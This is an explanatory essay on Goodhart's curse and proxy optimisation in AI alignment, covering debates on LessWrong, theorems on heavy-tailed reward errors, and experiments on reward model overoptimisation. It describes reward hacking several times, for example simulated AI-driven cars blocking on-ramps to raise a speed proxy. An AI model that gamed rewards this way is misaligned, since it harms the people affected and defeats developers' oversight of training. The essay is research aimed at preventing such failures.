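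That is a good objection to relying on exact imitation, but one can limit a search without imitating anybody. An AI that takes the best of ten sentences searches less than one that takes the best of a billion, whatever its abilities. Using many copies can undo the limit, though. If a million copies each propose a sentence and someone keeps the highest-rated one, the whole search is a million times as wide as a single copy's.

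Charlie Steiner objected to Ngo's comparison between debate and Go. Players know the exact rules of Go and need help only in searching the possible games. Debate would work the same way only if people could always recognise a good argument. If they have exploitable weaknesses, the search will look for them, and alignment would really come from whatever fixes those weaknesses. Rafael Harth suggested training debate on physics and mathematics, with the eventual aim of asking for a provably secure alignment proposal. Steiner answered that defining "alignment" is itself a moral question, and thought that even with a settled definition, success would depend on how bad people are at judging arguments.

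### Turner and his brother

These replies accept that a strong enough search would be dangerous, but Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, questioned whether imperfect values lead to disaster. *People care about each other even though they have imperfect motivational pointers?* (Turner, 2022) presents his objection as a dialogue with an imagined Yudkowsky. Turner wrote it in early August 2022 and posted it on LessWrong on 8 November. A "motivational pointer" is whatever makes one mind care about what another wants.

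Turner quotes the passage in Arbital's article about having an AI treat U as an estimate of V. According to the article, the curse will "magnify and blow up any error" in how the programmers define this, too. Turner takes the general argument to be that optimising an imperfect representation of someone's values hard enough will destroy what they care about.

He then applies it to himself, supposing that he gradually became very old and very intelligent. He wants his brother to have a good life by his brother's own standards, but he presumably represents those standards imperfectly. If the curse ruins every imperfect pointer, the more intelligent Turner would bring about a future that his brother deeply regretted. Turner thinks this is plainly false, because he can imagine the relevant choices and knows that he wouldn't make them. He would also refuse any improvement to his mind that he foresaw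 would make him stop caring. Turner also believes that a future ruled by his brother as a superintelligent dictator would contain a lot of value for him, even if it could be quite bad for other reasons.

To illustrate the statistical part of the curse, Turner describes a raffle whose winner chooses one prize. One prize is a book worth 10, and the winner's estimate of its value has a standard deviation of 1. The others are widgets worth 1, and the estimates of their values have a standard deviation of 4. Turner gives no probabilities, but his figures imply the following results for a winner who takes the prize with the highest estimate.

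| Prizes | Chance of taking a widget | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5% | 9.9 |
| 10 | 12% | 8.9 |
| 100 | 68% | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 1.0 |

Considering more prizes makes the result worse, as the harm claim requires. But the result isn't terrible, because a widget is still worth 1. With 100 prizes, the winner also does much better than someone who picks at random, who would get about 1.1 on average. The raffle gives no reason to expect that optimisation will reduce anyone's values to nothing, since that would require options far worse than a widget.

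Turner similarly uses the word "regret" in two senses. He describes the curse as the claim that a search over a trillion plans can lead to high regret under V. In decision theory, regret is the difference between the best available result and the one obtained, so this is the shortfall claim. Turner then infers that his brother would deeply regret what he had done, which is the harm claim. Suppose the brother's present life is worth 1, the best possible future is worth 1,000 and Turner gives him one worth 400. The regret in the technical sense is 600, but the brother is far better off than before. Turner's confidence that he wouldn't do anything horrible to his brother is therefore evidence against harm but not against a large shortfall.

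### The imagined Yudkowsky

Turner wrote both sides of the dialogue and does not claim that Yudkowsky would endorse the replies written for him. The imagined Yudkowsky first says it is unsurprising that humans pursue human values. He argues that evolution selected for cooperation among relatives, so the brain has complicated machinery for caring about a brother, and that such caring feels simple only because of this machinery.

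Turner answers that this explains how the mechanism arose, not how it works. Evolution failed to make people value spreading their genes as such, yet on this account it gave them a concern for relatives precise enough to survive both the modern world and a great increase in intelligence. Turner thinks it more likely that the concern is imperfect and that imperfection does less damage than the argument implies.

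The imagined Yudkowsky next points to mild optimisation, saying that people don't search powerfully enough to bring about the worst forms of the curse. This reply fits the Arbital article best. Turner objects that he doesn't know what "powerful enough search" means or why he should expect future AIs to do it. The imagined Yudkowsky answers that Turner is generalising from the messy human mind, and that an AI's heuristics will become more coherent and efficient. Turner calls this an appeal to authority that doesn't explain why the argument doesn't apply to him and his brother. He leaves his opponent's last turn blank except for the note "I don't really know what he'd say here".

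When Turner published the dialogue, he wrote in an opening note that he now considered the presentation somewhat confused and better understood where the problems in the standard view of alignment arise. He published an edited version because he thought something was better than nothing. In a footnote, he added that people may find it hard to increase their intelligence while preserving their values, though he thought his main point still stood. He also recommended an argument by the researcher Katja Grace that small differences between utility functions may not be catastrophic.

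### Readers' answers

One commenter under Turner's post denied that introspection could settle the matter. Turner knows that he would side with his brother if he noticed a difference between what he was pursuing and what his brother wanted, but the commenter argued that his ability to notice such differences is also imperfect and would fail if the curse took effect. Turner replied that he still predicted a good outcome when he asked about his brother's behaviour instead of his own. The commenter allowed that the prediction might be true but pointed out that people are often wrong about their future selves, for example when they are five.

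The same commenter suggested that Turner's care might be perfect in the sense that matters. Someone who makes mistakes now but would correct them with more knowledge and intelligence has the right target, even if their estimates are poor. In the notation of Arbital's article, T equals V, and U approaches V as they learn. "Whatever my brother values" is a fairly simple target that evolution might have produced, whereas a full list of his values would be much more complicated. If this is right, the brothers aren't a counterexample to Yudkowsky's argument about wrong targets. They do suggest that a mind can have the right target without anyone having written it out in detail.

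Another commenter thought that most people would fail Turner's test. They argued that a Stone Age or medieval person with superintelligent power would probably make their loved ones miserable by imposing some ideology or crude idea of happiness on them. In the commenter's view, people learned over thousands of years to care for each other well because the people being cared for could object and had some power to insist. Someone replied that Stone Age people who understood what they were doing would probably have given their families plenty of resources and other nice things. Neither claim can be tested, but the first commenter did identify something missing from Turner's example, since a superintelligent brother could ignore objections that an ordinary one has to deal with.

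Another reader answered that Goodhart's curse is an informal statement and never meant that every difference between U and V leads to ruin. The reader argued that, among all possible minds, the difference between two humans is practically zero, while programmers can't yet specify a utility function that has even a correlation of 0.5 with humanity's. This reading is sensible, but it drops the word "any" from the phrase Turner quoted. Correlation is also the wrong test. In Yudkowsky's omelet example with an error variance of 10, the correlation between U and V is only 0.30, yet selection helps at every score. In Garrabrant's example with whole numbers, the correlation is 0.994, yet a wide search ends with nothing.

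If small errors in values were enough to cause catastrophe, people would have reason to fear each other's values as well as those of AIs. The essayist Joe Carlsmith later discussed a related complaint by the economist Robin Hanson, that writers on AI risk treat AIs as alien and want too much control over the values that shape the future. Carlsmith found parts of the complaint unconvincing but thought extremal Goodhart and the fragility of value should make people more uncomfortable about it.

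Another commenter proposed a technical remedy for the optimizer's curse. An agent often chooses between keeping many options open and committing to the one that currently looks best. If it values each course by its highest estimate, the two appear equally good, because this method ignores that the agent will know more later. With ten options in the normal model with equal variances, the highest estimate averages 2.18 either way. Committing to that option yields 1.09 on average, while waiting until the true values are known yields 1.54. An agent that took its future knowledge into account would avoid some of the damage from noisy estimates, but waiting doesn't help if it is learning about the wrong target.

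### Caring without maximising

Turner accepts the overestimation claim. He agrees that if he rated "a trillion zillion plans" for improving himself, the highest-rated plan wouldn't be the best and might be worse than doing nothing. He answers that he already knows choosing plans this way is a bad way to make decisions, so he wouldn't do it.

His objection is therefore strongest against the assumption that a more intelligent agent will maximise over an enormous set of plans. Elsewhere Turner argues that values guide a search rather than give it a score to maximise. For example, someone who cares about a brother thinks of ways to help him, without searching every possible action for the one that produces the strongest impression of having helped.

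*AGI will have learnt utility functions* takes the opposite view of how advanced AIs will work. It argues that if an AI plans with an imperfect learned model of reward, its planner will in effect act as an adversary to that model, trying to reach unfamiliar situations in which the model wrongly predicts a high reward. A participant in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* likewise complains that Turner and his associates imagine "much weaker optimization processes" than Yudkowsky does. This disagreement is about how future AIs will make decisions, so it can't be resolved by a proof about the highest of several noisy estimates, or by the example of billions of people who care about one another, since none of them has ever searched as widely as Yudkowsky fears an AI will.

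Turner's solution also depends on having the right goal. He avoids the dangerous search because he already wants what is good for his brother and foresees that the search would hurt him. An AI with a mistaken target would have a similar reason to avoid plans that only seemed to serve that target, but not plans that served it at people's expense. For example, an AI that wanted smiles would take care not to miscount them, but would still fill the universe with molecular smiley faces.

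## Mathematical answers to the question Arbital left open, 2023 to 2026

In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (May 2023), Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa tried to supply some of the conditions for Goodhart's curse that Yudkowsky's Arbital article had left open. They asked how hard one should optimise a flawed measurement and found that the answer depends on how often the measurement is wildly wrong. A comment under the Arbital article links to their post as progress on the open question.

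### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

Thomas and Kwa model the proxy as U = V + D, where V is the true value and D is an error independent of V. They treat optimisation as discarding every option that scores below a threshold t and picking at random from the rest. In the normal model, the average V of the remaining options keeps increasing as t rises, so optimising the proxy is inefficient but still increases true value. Thomas came to think this model too optimistic, because very large errors are so rare in a normal distribution.

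Their technical follow-up, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, proves two results:

- Suppose the error is heavy-tailed, and high values of V become rare faster than large errors do, by more than a factor proportional to t. Then the average V of the remaining options eventually falls back to the average of all options.
- Suppose the tail of the error is thinner than any exponential curve, as it is for normal or bounded errors, and V has no upper limit. Then the average V of the remaining options grows without limit.

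An option with true value v passes the threshold if its error is at least t − v. Its chance of passing, compared with that of an option worth 0, is therefore

Pr(D ≥ t − v) / Pr(D ≥ t).

If the threshold is 20 and the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, an option worth 2 is (20/18)³, or 1.37, times as likely to pass as an option worth 0. If the error is instead normal with a standard deviation of 1, the option worth 2 is about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ times as likely to pass. As the threshold rises, the first ratio approaches 1, and a high score no longer distinguishes good options from mediocre ones. Most of the proof shows that unusual cases don't change this conclusion. The condition on V rules out the most important of these cases, in which V alone is large enough to reach the threshold.

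For a numerical comparison, suppose V is equally likely to be 1 or −1 and the error has variance 3. In one case the error is normal, and in the other it follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a power-law tail. The correlation between U and V is 0.5 in both cases.

| Options kept | Average V, normal error | Average V, power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 |
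| Top half | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Top 10% | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Top 1% | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.13 |

The power-law proxy is better for gentle selection, because most of its errors are small. It works best when one keeps roughly the top fifth, which gives an average V of about 0.76. Stricter selection mostly picks out huge errors. The correlation alone doesn't distinguish the two proxies.

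The overestimation and shortfall claims hold in both columns, but the harm claim holds only in the second. Thomas and Kwa found a condition under which optimising harder backfires even though the error is independent of the true value. They regard this as regressional Goodhart, which is therefore not always benign. They call their result "catastrophic Goodhart" and use "Goodhart's Curse" only when referring to Arbital.

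### A return to the average

Average V in the last column falls towards 0 but can't fall below it, because V and the error are independent. Among options with the same error, d, the ones that pass are those with a V of at least t − d, and removing the lowest values of V can only raise the average. This holds for every d, so it holds overall. Selecting on a proxy with independent error can end up no better than choosing at random, but on average it can't be worse.

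One reader objected to the word "catastrophic" because ending up where one started isn't very bad, and a company might take the theorem as proof that optimisation does no harm in the worst case. The authors replied that they had meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", in which a machine-learning model completely loses one skill while learning another. They added that a random choice isn't always a harmless baseline, since a superintelligent system that put the world into a random state could cause a global catastrophe.

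That reply is fair, but in such a case the danger comes from the options available, not from selecting among them. The harm claim has two versions. In the weaker version, V falls from its peak as optimisation continues. In the stronger version, V falls below what people would have had without optimising at all, as in Yudkowsky's example of molecular smiley faces. The independence assumption rules out the stronger version.

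Thomas and Kwa didn't think the assumption was realistic. More ambitious plans tend to have larger effects and to be harder to judge, so V and D should both vary more for them. Another commenter added that independent noise is a poor model of a proxy, such as smiles, that works in ordinary life but fails in unfamiliar conditions.

### Negative correlation among the highest scores

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also add an error to the goal, but they ask whether U and V remain correlated among the highest-scoring options. Under what they call the weak Goodhart's law, this correlation goes to zero and further selection is useless. Under the strong law, it becomes negative and further selection is harmful.

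When V is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the correlation is exactly zero above a certain threshold, and the average V stops changing. When V and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation approaches zero extremely slowly, and the average V keeps rising. A power-law error makes the correlation negative.

The negative correlation arises because the larger a power-law error has to be, the further it tends to overshoot. Suppose the density of the error falls as x^−3.5 and the threshold is 10. Options worth 0 pass only if their error is at least 10, and those that pass score about 16.7 on average. Options worth 1 need an error of only 9, and those that pass average 16. The worst options that pass therefore tend to score higher than the best ones. Even when the errors are very small overall, the correlation among the top options can be about −0.5.

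This proves the weaker form of harm. With a bounded goal and an independent power-law error, the average V rises, drops sharply and returns to the average for all options, as in Thomas and Kwa's theorem. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a limit on how selective one can safely be. Under this limit, a correlation of 0.9 between U and V makes it unsafe to select much more narrowly than the top half, and choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. Their calculation assumes the error is small compared with the variation in V, so it doesn't apply to poor proxies. At the correlation of 0.5 in the table above, it would rule out any selection, even though keeping the top fifth works well.

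### Errors that depend on the true value

For V to fall below the average, the error has to depend on V. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* gives an example in the answer to an exercise. True values are spread symmetrically around 0, and large ones are exponentially rare in both directions. The evaluator measures every good option exactly. For a bad option with value v, it adds or subtracts v² − v with equal probability, so it is unbiased at every true value. When it adds, the bad option scores v². An option worth −10 can therefore score 100, the same as a good option worth 100.

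Options that score at least 1 have an average true value of 0.67. The average is −1.3 for options that score at least 4 and −11 for those that score at least 100, and it falls without limit as the threshold continues to rise. This proves the stronger form of the harm claim for an evaluator with no bias.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that this can happen even if the error has the same variance at every true value, provided that its tail is heavier for worse options. In Yudkowsky's example of ten actions, by contrast, the error had a much larger variance for the bad actions. Checking only the average and variance of the error would not reveal the problem with El-Mhamdi and Hoang's proxy.

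*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple rule for cases where V is bounded and the errors are normal with a spread that depends on V. Almost all options with extremely high scores have the true value at which the spread is largest. If that value is below average, a wide enough search does worse than picking at random. The ten actions fit this rule exactly. In simulations where V had a standard deviation of 1 and the noise was greatest for the worst options, the result fell by as much as 1.9 from its peak, to below that of a random choice. One of the proxies that failed still had a ranking accuracy of 0.83.

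The turning point can be very sensitive to the spread. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers an AI that generates n answers to a question and submits the one with the highest score. Suppose the scores of correct answers are normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers have mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

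n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²].

With means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, n* is about 7. Lowering the second standard deviation to 1.2 raises n* to about 270,000. Testers who tried a thousand answers would find the problem in the first case and probably miss it in the second. For Yudkowsky's ten actions the formula gives about 1, which fits the earlier finding that the search did best with one good action and one bad one. The formula is only an approximation, though, and is least reliable when n is small.

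Dependence doesn't always do harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and work through two cases. In the first, V and D are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. Above a high threshold t, the average V is approximately

t · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

This grows with t whenever V varies more than the error does. The numerator, a + c, is the covariance of U and V, so in a jointly normal model, selection can do harm only if the proxy was negatively correlated with the goal before selection. Majka and El-Mhamdi call the harmless case "benign" because V keeps rising even as its correlation with U among the top options fades.

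In their second case, V ends up below its average. V is exponential with a mean of 1, and large errors are likely only when V is close to zero. Above a high threshold t, the average V is approximately (η/t)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible error and a larger b here means a thinner tail. If η is 1, the average at a threshold of 10 is about 0.01 when b is 3 and about 0.001 when b is 4. The thinner tail is worse because a large error then requires an even smaller V, so "heavy tails are dangerous" is a poor rule when errors depend on true values. Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve "strong" for cases where V falls to its minimum, a more demanding definition than El-Mhamdi and Hoang's.

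### Penalties for moving away from the starting point

The results so far concern selection from a fixed set of options. Developers of language models often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which they train a reward model to predict people's ratings and then train the language model to earn high rewards. To limit the effect of mistakes in the reward model, they usually penalise the language model for moving away from its starting behaviour. The standard penalty is the KL divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's new probability to its original probability, averaged over the new model's outputs.

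*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), a NeurIPS paper that grew out of the 2023 posts, proves that this penalty can fail if the rewards are heavy-tailed, because a model can then earn an arbitrarily high average reward at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose the starting model earns a reward above x with probability 1/x³, and a new model differs only in earning rewards above a million once in 100,000 outputs instead of once in 10¹⁸. The average reward rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003. If V is light-tailed, its average can't rise much at such a small divergence.

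This proves an extreme version of the overestimation claim, since the score can be arbitrarily high while V stays where it was. It also implies a shortfall wherever a better model was available, but it doesn't prove harm. The theorem shows that such models exist but doesn't show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both grow, possibly along with V. They also prove that weakening the penalty makes V grow without limit when V and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* reports an experiment with a KL penalty in which true reward, as judged by a separate evaluation model, first rose with the proxy and then collapsed, but the researchers had deliberately made the proxy heavy-tailed.

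Light tails don't guarantee that expected V grows without limit as the score rises, unless the error is also independent of V. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a variance of 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and the error is zero otherwise. Very high scores then nearly always come from options with V between −1 and 1, so expected V stays bounded. They put its limit at 0, but it should be 1, because normal noise of equal spread still favours the best of those options. Their main point still holds. Removing the error from the options with the highest V makes selection less successful, because those options no longer benefit from lucky errors.

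Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, presented at ICLR, another machine-learning conference, obtained a guarantee that requires neither independence nor thin tails. They measure the distance from the starting behaviour by the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is much more sensitive to outputs that used to be very rare. The change that cost 0.0003 in KL divergence has a χ² of about 100 million. If r is the correlation between U and V under the starting behaviour, and each gain is in standard deviations, then

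gain in V ≥ [gain in U − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r.

This follows from splitting U into r times V plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder W that is uncorrelated with V, with U, V and W each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Changing the behaviour can't shift the average of W by more than √χ². Subtracting the largest possible contribution of W from the gain in U leaves the least that V can have contributed.

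The guarantee is conservative. Picking at random from the top fraction f of options gives a χ² of 1/f − 1. In the normal model with equal variances, r is about 0.71. Picking from the top half then guarantees a rise in V of at least 0.13 standard deviations, and the actual rise is 0.56. When selection narrows to the top fifth, the theorem no longer guarantees any gain, although the actual gain is still growing. The theorem limits how much harm a proxy can do and gives a condition that rules out the stronger form of harm.

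Laidlaw and colleagues define "reward hacking" as that stronger form, in which optimising a correlated proxy leaves the true reward below that of the starting behaviour. They observed it in all five of their test environments when they optimised without a penalty. In a traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short commutes. The AI-controlled cars learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the highway moving and left other drivers stuck. The true reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380. When they added a χ² penalty on the states and actions the system reached, the true reward rose to −1,150 instead.

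For language models, the χ² penalty raised the true reward from 16.37 to 16.94, slightly more than the usual KL penalty, which raised it to 16.81. These figures are for the best penalty strength tried, which developers would struggle to identify without the true reward. A later paper, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, objects that the method optimises against one fixed proxy and offers no strong guarantee for wider classes of correlated proxies.

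### A proxy that leaves something out

Optimising a proxy that leaves out something people value can cause harm even without noise. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* had already modelled this in 2020. In its model, the world has several valuable features that compete for limited resources, and the proxy includes only some of those features. Resources used for an omitted feature could have raised the proxy instead, so full optimisation drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level. This is close to Yudkowsky's second argument from July 2016.

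Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper, asks when that outcome is actually bad. The 2020 paper had relied on a condition under which the loss can be as large as one likes if the lowest possible level of some uncounted feature is low enough. Neth objects that the level may not be that low, and that the condition wrongly excludes any measure of value with a limit to how bad things can get. Two other conditions replace it:

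- Minimal Balance: the best achievable state keeps at least one uncounted feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then misses the best state, which is the shortfall claim.
- Actual Balance: some uncounted feature is above its minimum today, and every achievable state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than they are now, which is the stronger form of the harm claim.

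In one of Neth's examples, people value happiness, x, and beauty, y, equally, so true value is x + y. Resources limit them to states where 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An optimiser that counts only happiness ends with 4.25 of it and no beauty, about 2.4 short of the best total. This harms people who started with 3 of each, because their total falls from 6 to 4.25, but not people who started with 2 of each, whose total rises from 4 to 4.25.

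Actual Balance, the assumption that losing the neglected feature would be worse than the present, is already close to the proof's conclusion. Neth contributes a clear statement of what someone who predicts harm has to defend. The assumption seems plausible for a feature such as human freedom and less so for minor ones. Neth acknowledges that the proof does not show how soon the harm begins, and true value may rise for a long time first. Neth calls the effect "proxy failure" and never uses the word "curse".

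### Errors in real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha, for heavy-tailed rewards. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences that a Llama chat model had written. The rewards for the Llama text looked approximately normal, as did Pythia's rewards for random tokens. Starling's rewards for random tokens were harder to classify.

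Random samples reveal little about extremes, so they also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add over 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. This is some evidence against heavy tails in the distribution of U, but nobody measured V, so the light-tailed error is an inference.

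Light tails don't explain why optimising small reward models too hard reduces the true reward, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found. This would not happen if the error were both light-tailed and independent of V. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the error probably depends on V. If so, measuring the tail alone can't show whether optimisation is safe.

Gui and colleagues avoid this difficulty by using tasks with answers that can be checked, so V is whether an answer is correct. For each question, they rank the answers by score and calculate how often the answers at each rank are correct. They prove that if correctness never falls as rank rises, generating more answers and choosing the highest-scoring one never lowers average correctness. If correctness rises to a single peak and then falls all the way to the top rank, the best number of answers to generate is finite. This condition for the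 harm claim requires no assumption about how the error arises.

The researchers examined 65 combinations of task and reward model in a public dataset with 32 answers to each question. The combinations covered five tasks and answers from four language models. Failures among the top-scoring answers were rare, and all of them occurred in code generation. The researchers split the data into two halves. When the four highest-scoring answers in one half were correct less often than average, they used that half to choose a cap on the number of answers, then tested the cap on the other half. Below-average accuracy among the top four reliably predicted where a cap would help, but ordinary ranking accuracy predicted it about as well.

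In a more controlled experiment, four reward models scored 256 answers to each problem from two sets of mathematics questions. When the reward models were given both the question and the answer, none showed a statistically reliable decline in correctness. The one clear failure came from a reward model called Tulu when it scored answers to the harder problems without the questions. Correctness peaked when Tulu selected from four answers and was 6 percentage points lower with 256 (95% interval: 3 to 9 points). Among the top 1% of answers by score, correctness was 3 points below average. The failure disappeared when a placeholder replaced the question, so missing information alone doesn't explain it.

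These results suggest that moderate selection with current reward models usually helps, at least on tasks with checkable answers. They can't rule out a decline when selecting from more answers, because choosing the best of n depends mainly on the top 1/n of the ranking. If the reward model is unreliable only in the top thousandth, a test with 32 answers per question will almost always miss the problem, and detecting it will take about a thousand.

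## How far the term spread and which names are used instead

Most researchers who worked out when optimising a proxy does harm didn't use the term "Goodhart's curse". El-Mhamdi and Hoang, for instance, wrote about Goodhart's law. Few people have used the exact phrase since 2017, and nearly all of them wrote on LessWrong or sites connected with it.

### Who has used the phrase

The table lists the main known uses. The latest is in *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, a reading list that LessWrong's staff published in February 2025.

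| Date | Writer and place | Sense |
|---|---|---|
| By September 2017 | Yudkowsky, Arbital | Overestimation in the definition, harm in the wider gloss |
| September 2017 | Garrabrant, Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum | All three claims, through three mechanisms |
| July 2018, revised August 2019 | Worley, preprint | Overestimation, as a premise for predicting harm |
| August 2019 | Worley, LessWrong post | The same |
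| January 2021 | Yudkowsky, LessWrong comment | Overestimation in the restatement, harm in the conclusion |
| November 2022 | Turner, LessWrong post | Shortfall and harm, both described as regret |
| May 2023 | Thomas and Kwa, LessWrong posts | Only as the name of the problem on Arbital |
| February 2025 | LessWrong's staff, reading list | Arbital's opening sentence, which makes none of the three claims |

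MIRI also used the phrase in a footnote to Soares's talk, and several readers used it in comments under the posts in the table. The January 2021 comment is Yudkowsky's last known use of the phrase.

Worley's paper was under review at a journal in 2018 and in print by March 2020, so the phrase has probably passed peer review once. As of December 2026, three searches of arXiv, the main preprint server for machine learning, found it only in that paper. One search of PubMed and one of news coverage found nothing. None of these searches specifically targeted theses, books or laboratory reports, and search engines find only text they have indexed, so the phrase may well appear elsewhere. The searches show that it is rare, but they can't rule out its use by a particular laboratory or author.

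The term's rarity is clearer from LessWrong's page on *Goodhart's law*, which collects about 150 posts, the latest from September 2026. Roughly 50 have "Goodhart" in the title, but only Garrabrant's post on the three levels and Worley's 2019 post have "Goodhart's Curse". Those two have 7 and 25 points from readers' votes, compared with 237 for *Goodhart Taxonomy*. Counting titles misses some discussions of the curse, such as Turner's post, which covers it at length.

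### From Arbital to LessWrong's wiki

Arbital's founders saw it as a successor to Wikipedia, but they discontinued the project in 2017, the year of the term's earliest confirmed appearance. In the site's last years, users could not create accounts or log in, and pages loaded slowly or not at all. On 20 February 2025, LessWrong's staff announced in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* that they had worked with MIRI to move the public articles to LessWrong's wiki. Old links would redirect to the new pages once Yudkowsky approved.

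Anyone can propose changes to LessWrong's wiki, but the staff set a higher bar for edits to good articles written in one person's voice. LessWrong's copy of Yudkowsky's article still has the same wording as a mirror of the original, apart from one damaged credit. Yudkowsky credited Scott Garrabrant with the harmless normal example, but the text now reads "Observation due to 111", presumably because the import replaced Garrabrant's name with an account number.

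Goodhart's Curse is 31st of the 38 articles on the reading list that accompanied the import, directly after edge instantiation. It is in the second tier, for articles that the staff considered good but less accessible or of less general interest. Mild optimisation, one of Yudkowsky's proposed remedies for the curse, is in the first tier. The staff chose and ordered the articles using their own taste and feedback from paid test readers, and they note that neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI endorsed the selection.

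LessWrong's page on Goodhart's law is much shorter, and contributors were still editing it in July 2026. Its example is a Soviet factory that was judged by the number of shoes it made and turned out lots of tiny, useless ones. The contributors explain that a proxy describes only part of the real goal, and that an optimiser pursues the whole proxy, including the parts nobody wanted.

That explanation fits a target that leaves something out, but the literal definition of the curse covers the normal model, where the explanation doesn't fit because the proxy never breaks down.

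The two pages also work differently. LessWrong's page on Goodhart's law is a tag, so authors and readers can attach new posts to it. The staff thought most of the Arbital articles made more sense as plain wiki pages, which don't collect posts. Someone looking for recent work on the problem is therefore more likely to find it through the page on the law than through the one on the curse. The Effective Altruism Forum also has a page on Goodhart's law, which lists Garrabrant's taxonomy and Wikipedia as further reading, but not Yudkowsky's article.

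### Goodhart's law as a claim about harm

Outside these forums, "Goodhart's law" is the usual name. In April 2022 OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* quoted the version about measures that become targets and said the company has to deal with it when an objective is difficult or costly to measure. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues also refer to the law in a 2025 paper proposing a "Scientist AI", a system meant to explain the world without acting in it.

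Some researchers have given the old name a much more definite meaning. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) write in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that the law predicts that optimising an imperfect proxy beyond some critical point lowers performance on the true objective. This is the harm claim, which neither Goodhart nor Strathern made.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the effect geometrically. They represent an AI's possible behaviours as a region with straight edges, and each reward function as the direction in which that reward increases. Training moves in the proxy reward's direction until it reaches an edge, then follows that edge. If the angle between the proxy and true reward directions is too wide, following the edge raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

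Suppose, for example, that an AI can produce amounts x and y of two goods, and its resources limit 2x + y to 3. The true reward is x and the proxy is x + y. Training starts with none of either good and always makes the change that raises the proxy fastest, so at first x and y grow equally. At x = y = 1 the AI reaches its limit. It can then raise the proxy only by giving up some x for twice as much y, and it ends with no x and 3 of y. The proxy rises from 0 to 2 and then to 3, while the true reward rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0.

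If the true reward were x + 0.6y, the same path would never lower it, because each unit of x given up would bring in enough y to add 1.2 to the reward. A closer proxy can therefore avoid the problem entirely. The example has no noise, so the optimizer's curse is not involved.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses Goodhart's law to argue that developers need a limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI, since they can't tell in advance where further optimisation would start to do harm. The argument rests on two claims, which roughly match the two gaps in Yudkowsky's article: training never produces a model that perfectly satisfies the objective its developers wrote, and no written objective perfectly captures what they want.

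The premises are reasonable, but they show only that nobody can rule out harm. They don't show that harm is likely or where developers should set the limit. Gui and colleagues' method can sometimes find the breaking point, but it requires tasks with checkable answers, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* is about systems whose goals are much harder to measure.

### Reward hacking and overoptimisation

Machine-learning researchers more often use names for behaviour they can observe. "Reward hacking" usually means that an AI earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't intend. Laidlaw and colleagues also require that the true reward end up below that of the starting behaviour. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the name to choosing among answers from an already trained model, and cites economists' work on the winner's curse.

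"Reward model overoptimisation" is a narrower term. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) use it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* for the case in which optimising too hard against a learned model of human preferences lowers true performance, an effect they attribute to Goodhart's law. In their experiments, a large "gold" reward model stands in for human judgement and labels the data used to train smaller proxy models, so they can track both the gold and proxy scores as optimisation increases.

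When the optimiser picks the highest-scoring of n answers, they find that the gold score changes roughly as

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and disappears at twice that distance. For this kind of selection the KL divergence is about ln n − (n − 1)/n, which grows very slowly with n. If the gold score peaked at 512 answers, it would take more than three billion answers to lose the whole gain.

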